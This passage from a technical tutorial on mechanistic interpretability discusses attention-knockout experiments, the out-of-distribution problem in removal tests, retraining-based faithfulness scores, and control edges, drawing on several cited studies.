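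A joint knockout also disturbs the model more than a single one does, so it needs a control that blocks the same number of edges. In the two-route example, the fall to 0.20 is evidence of redundancy only if blocking two other edges with similar attention weights leaves the probability close to 0.90.

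## Checking that a blocked model still behaves normally

Blocking attention from one token to another can greatly change a model's predictions even if the model didn't need the blocked information. The block gives later layers a vector unlike those they received in training, partly because renormalisation enlarges the remaining attention weights, and they may handle this vector badly. Suppose that blocking attention from "in" to "France" lowers the probability of "Paris" from 0.90 to 0.20. This drop alone doesn't show whether the model lost the name of the country or the block disrupted its predictions in general.

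### Why unfamiliar inputs are a problem

An input is out-of-distribution if it is unlike the data a model was trained on. In 2019, Hooker and colleagues argued that such inputs make removal tests ambiguous, because a model may do worse either from losing information or from receiving an unfamiliar input. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, consider this argument too weak for a single trained model. They reason that if the prediction changes when words are removed, the removal caused the change, and that a model trained on such inputs would be a different model.

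Their own objection concerns people's expectation that an explanation will show what the model learned from its data. Suppose a BERT classifier has learned to label single words as positive or negative, and an experimenter replaces each word with a mask token that never appeared in that training. The importance of every word then depends on the model's output for the mask token. Since the data never taught the classifier what to output for this token, the output depends largely on the classifier's starting weights and training settings. Two equally accurate classifiers could therefore assign different importance to the same word.

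The same argument applies to blocked edges. A knockout correctly shows what a model does when an edge is blocked, but we can learn little from it about how the model normally works if the model's response to the block depends on accidents of training.

Some kinds of removal seem to disturb models less than others. Hase and colleagues removed the same random words from texts in five ways and compared the accuracy of BERT and RoBERTa classifiers. The two methods that lowered accuracy least were masking all attention to the words and replacing them with a mask token. Deleting the words lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on short film reviews by up to 4.7 points more than masking attention to them did. Setting the words' embeddings to zero lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10.5 points more than using the mask token did.

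This is mildly reassuring for attention knockout. But the experiment hid each removed word from every position in every layer, whereas a selective knockout creates a more unusual state in which some positions have read a word and others can't.

### Retraining after removal

One remedy is to train a new model on the reduced texts. Hooker and colleagues did the same with images in a test called ROAR (remove and retrain). They removed the pixels that an explanation ranked highest, trained a new model on the altered images, and compared it with a model trained on images with random pixels removed. In *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, Madsen, Meade and colleagues adapted the test to text by replacing words with a mask token.

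A retrained model can switch to whatever evidence is left, as Li and colleagues found with GloVe word vectors. Its performance then stays high, so a correct explanation of the original model looks wrong. Madsen and colleagues therefore mask the top 10% of tokens, retrain, rank the remaining tokens again with the new model, and repeat until they have masked everything.

They summarise the results in one score. Let $x$ be the share of tokens masked, $p(x)$ the performance when masking in ranked order, and $b(x)$ the performance when masking at random. The score is

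$$\frac{\int_0^1 \big(b(x) - p(x)\big)\,dx}{\int_0^1 \big(b(x) - b(1)\big)\,dx}$$

A score of zero means the ranking did no better than chance, while 100% would mean that performance immediately fell to the level reached when every token is masked. The table gives the scores for LSTM classifiers like those Jain and Wallace used, alongside the scores for the best of three gradient-based rankings.

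| Dataset | Attention | Best gradient-based ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Anemia | 7.6% | 4.9% |
| Diabetes | 66.5% | 57.4% |
| IMDB | 29.8% | 32.5% |
| SST | 15.7% | 37.8% |
| SNLI | 36.5% | 18.7% |
| bAbI, task 1 | 66.5% | 71.2% |
| bAbI, task 2 | 75.4% | 66.7% |
| bAbI, task 3 | 77.7% | 73.0% |

Attention did better than chance on all eight datasets, though barely on Anemia, and was among the best rankings on all but SST. Madsen and colleagues conclude that attention can be faithful, depending on the task and the model.

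This doesn't necessarily contradict Serrano and Smith, who found that gradients usually flipped decisions sooner than attention did. They tested the decisions of one finished network, while the retraining test measures how well a series of new networks predicts the correct labels. Attention could be good at finding words that the task requires and still be a poor guide to what drove a particular decision.

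The comparison may also favour attention. The gradient-based rankings explain the correct label, so using them to choose which tokens to mask can reveal that label. If masking removes "bad" only from negative reviews, any remaining "bad" signals a positive review, and the retrained model can use this. Madsen and colleagues say that such leaks can make a ranking look less faithful than it is, but not more. Attention weights don't depend on the correct label, so masking by attention should leak less.

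The largest drops in performance usually came from masking the first 10 or 20% of tokens in the ranking, which suggests that the rankings are most reliable at the top. But that is 18 to 36 tokens in an average IMDB review, so the result is weak evidence about the single most attended token.

Retraining also takes a lot of compute. With ten masking steps and five random starting points, testing one ranking on one dataset takes about 50 training runs. Madsen and colleagues expect the method to be hard to apply to large language models.

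Even with unlimited computing power, the retraining test would describe a type of network trained on a task rather than the particular model being explained. This matters even more for attention edges, because a network retrained without the link from "in" to "France" could learn to use "capital" as a relay, even if the original model depended on the direct link.

### Training once for missing words

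It takes less compute to teach the model to handle missing words before testing it. Hase and colleagues added a second copy of every text to the training data, with the same label but with 50 to 95% of the tokens removed at random. This lowered accuracy on complete texts by only 0.7 points on average. When they removed random words at test time, these models were up to 22.9 points more accurate than ordinary ones. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) takes a similar approach and runs the recursive masking test without retraining. At each step, it also checks whether the masked text still resembles the training data.

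On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short documents, Hase and colleagues used random search to find the words whose removal lowered a model's confidence most. Confidence fell by an average of 55.8 points in ordinary models and 31.6 points in models trained on inputs with words removed. Hase and colleagues attribute such differences to the unfamiliar inputs, which make it easier to push an ordinary model's confidence to an extreme. But the special training also rewards a model for finding the label from a few remaining words, so part of the difference may be a real change in what the model relies on.

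### Comparing blocked attention with rewritten reasoning

When retraining is impractical, researchers can compare a knockout with an intervention that leaves the network intact. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (*Thought Anchors*, 2025) did this with R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a model that reasons in writing before it answers. They chose ten maths problems that the model solved 25–75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect reasoning trace for each. The 20 traces averaged 144 sentences.

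The knockout stopped all later tokens from attending to one sentence, in every head and layer. With the text unchanged, the experiment measured how much the predicted probabilities changed in each later sentence.

For the comparison, they let the model write 100 new continuations from the point just before that sentence, and kept those that began with a sentence of different meaning. They then calculated the original sentence's influence on a later one as

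$$P(\text{later sentence appears} \mid \text{original kept}) - P(\text{later sentence appears} \mid \text{original replaced})$$

and counted any sentence with a similar meaning as an appearance. In a problem about page numbers, for example, a plan to count the 4s in the units place raised the probability of a later sentence that starts on the 4s by 0.39. The model writes these continuations itself with all its attention links open, so its internal states should be normal.

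The knockout and resampling effects had a positive rank correlation in 19 of the 20 traces. The mean correlation was 0.20 overall and 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart.

This agreement is weak. If both measures are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.20 means they put two randomly chosen links in the same order about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. At 0.34, they do so about 62% of the time. The knockout therefore seems to detect some real influence, but not reliably enough to establish that one particular sentence mattered.

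Bogdan and colleagues consider the correlations substantial, given that the two methods measure partly different things and resampling is noisy. Resampling includes influence that passes through new sentences in between, whereas the knockout keeps those sentences fixed. With 100 continuations of each kind, and about half of the replacements discarded as too similar, the standard error of an influence can reach 0.09. Several of the influences listed for the page-number problem are only 0.06 to 0.12. The low correlation therefore gives the knockouts only modest support, though it doesn't prove that they were misleading. Bogdan and colleagues also list out-of-distribution information as a limitation of the method.

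They also identified "receiver heads", which concentrate their attention on a few earlier sentences. The attention a sentence received through these heads had a mean rank correlation of 0.22 with its resampled effect on later sentences, and 0.19 with its knockout effect. Attention weights from selected heads thus agreed with resampling about as well as the knockout did (0.20), and required much less computation. However, the 0.22 and the 0.20 are not directly comparable, since one is based on rankings of sentences and the other on rankings of sentence pairs. A sentence's position in the trace also affects how much attention it receives.

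### Looking at the answers a blocked model gives

A simpler check is to look at what the blocked model predicts in place of the original answer. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on text split into single characters. The models could still answer many questions, and their internal vectors came to represent whole words. Blocking attention between characters of the same word from an early layer onwards lowered accuracy substantially, but starting the block in later layers did much less harm.

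To check whether this block simply broke the model, Yang and colleagues asked it for the capital of France and blocked attention only among the six letters of "France". The probability of "Paris" fell from 0.9998 to 0.18, while "Rome" rose to 0.17, "Berlin" to 0.12 and "Madrid" to 0.07. Seven of the ten most likely tokens were national capitals, and together they had 61% of the probability. The other three included Toronto and Frankfurt.

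This is the expected result if the model lost the information about the country but still processed the rest of the question normally. A general breakdown would more likely have produced unrelated words. "Paris" also remained the most likely answer.

The evidence is limited to one question, and Yang and colleagues don't say which model they used. The block was also much milder than in their main experiments, where they blocked attention within every word of the text. A stricter test would be to ask the intact model for the capital of an unnamed country and compare its probabilities with the blocked model's. If the block only removes the country's identity, the two sets should be similar.

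### Blocking other edges in the same layers

Khan, P and Shaik (2026) made more use of control edges in *Deneb-Vritra*. They studied Laya, a 421-million-parameter network that chooses between answer options. Each option has a name, such as "billing", and a description of what it covers. The network computes each option's score at a marker token placed before the option.

To find out whether Laya follows names or descriptions, they moved each name onto another option's description. Their fine-tuned version followed the name instead of the description on 66.9% of 320 questions, which they call the name shortcut. They then blocked attention from each marker to its own option's name in layers 14 to 17 of 28, and blocked other kinds of edges in the same layers for comparison.

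| Blocked in layers 14 to 17 | Followed the moved name | Correct with names in place |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.9% | 90.3% |
| Marker to its own name | 16.2% | 90.0% |
| Marker to its own description | 86.2% | 88.4% |
| Marker to the question | 66.6% | 90.9% |
| Marker to the text being judged | 67.5% | 90.3% |
| Marker to other options | 66.9% | 90.3% |
| Name to its own description | 71.9% | 89.7% |

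Averaged over all layers, the markers gave 24.9% of their attention to the question, 17.3% to the text and only 5.4% to their own names. The blocks that made almost no difference therefore probably removed more attention than the one that nearly eliminated the shortcut. This makes it unlikely that the effect came from removing a large amount of attention. (The text must still reach the markers somehow, presumably through other tokens.)

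The block also made the answers more accurate, which would be unlikely if it had disrupted the model in general. On two sets of options that Khan and colleagues had not used to choose components, it raised the share of answers matching the correct description from 23.1% to 77.5%.

The unchanged accuracy with names in place is weaker evidence of normal behaviour, because either the name or the description is usually enough to choose correctly. When Khan and colleagues deleted the descriptions, the four-layer block lowered accuracy from 83.8% to 61.5%, and blocking the same edges in all 28 layers lowered it to 12.7%. Random guessing would score about 25%, so missing information alone does not explain the 12.7% result. A plausible reason is that each marker could still attend to every name except its own, so only the markers of the wrong options could attend to the correct name.

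Attention weights were a reasonable guide to the important layers but not to the important heads. Across 13 overlapping windows, the rank correlation between attention to the names and the effect of blocking it was 0.73. Across all 448 heads, the correlation between a head's attention to the names and the effect of removing it was 0.01. In the two heads with the largest effects, 71.8% and 0.0% of the markers' attention went to their own names. A head can also affect the shortcut by changing the vectors at other positions before the markers attend to them.

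### Controls to look for

The most useful control is to block a matched edge, which starts from the same query position, lies in the same layers and carries at least as much attention, but leads to a token that should be unimportant under the proposed explanation. If blocking it does equal damage, the original result provides little evidence about the information on the tested edge. The question edges in Laya nearly meet this standard, although the published averages cover all layers instead of only the four that were blocked.

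Removing random edges or heads provides a baseline, as in Floro and Benedetto's null distribution. Without one, a drop in accuracy can look like stronger evidence than it is that the removed heads have a special role. Bogdan and colleagues removed 512 of their model's 1,920 heads, chosen for being receiver heads, and accuracy on maths problems fell from 64.1% to 27.7%. When they instead removed 512 other heads from the same layers, accuracy fell to 37.3%, so nearly three quarters of the drop occurred without targeting receiver heads.

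A random control should also include a measure of performance that the intervention is not supposed to affect. When Khan and colleagues removed the 80 heads that contributed most to the name shortcut, the shortcut fell from 75.0% to 29.4% on the options not used to select the heads. But accuracy with names in place also fell from 90.3% to 41.9%, while removing 80 random heads lowered it only to 85.2%. Much of the drop in the shortcut may have come from damaging the model's general ability to choose between options.

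Testing several layer windows shows whether the effect depends on blocking the layers where the information should be moving. In Laya, blocking the name edges in any four-layer window within the first eight layers reduced the shortcut by at most 0.6 points. Khan and colleagues had predicted in writing that these early layers would matter most, and nine of their twelve predictions failed, so the layers they report are not just the ones they expected. Readers should also check whether the researchers chose the best window on the same examples they used to measure its effect.

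Finally, a second method should give a similar answer. Khan and colleagues ran Laya with the names moved and replaced its marker vectors with those from a run with the names in place. Replacing them after layer 12 recovered only 3 to 4% of the correct option's lost lead over its best competitor, while replacing them after layer 16 recovered 70 to 90%. The markers therefore seem to pick up information about the names at about the depth where blocking had its largest effect. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that replacing vectors also creates combinations that did not occur in training. But the inserted vectors come from a normal run, and a general disturbance would be unlikely to restore the correct answer.
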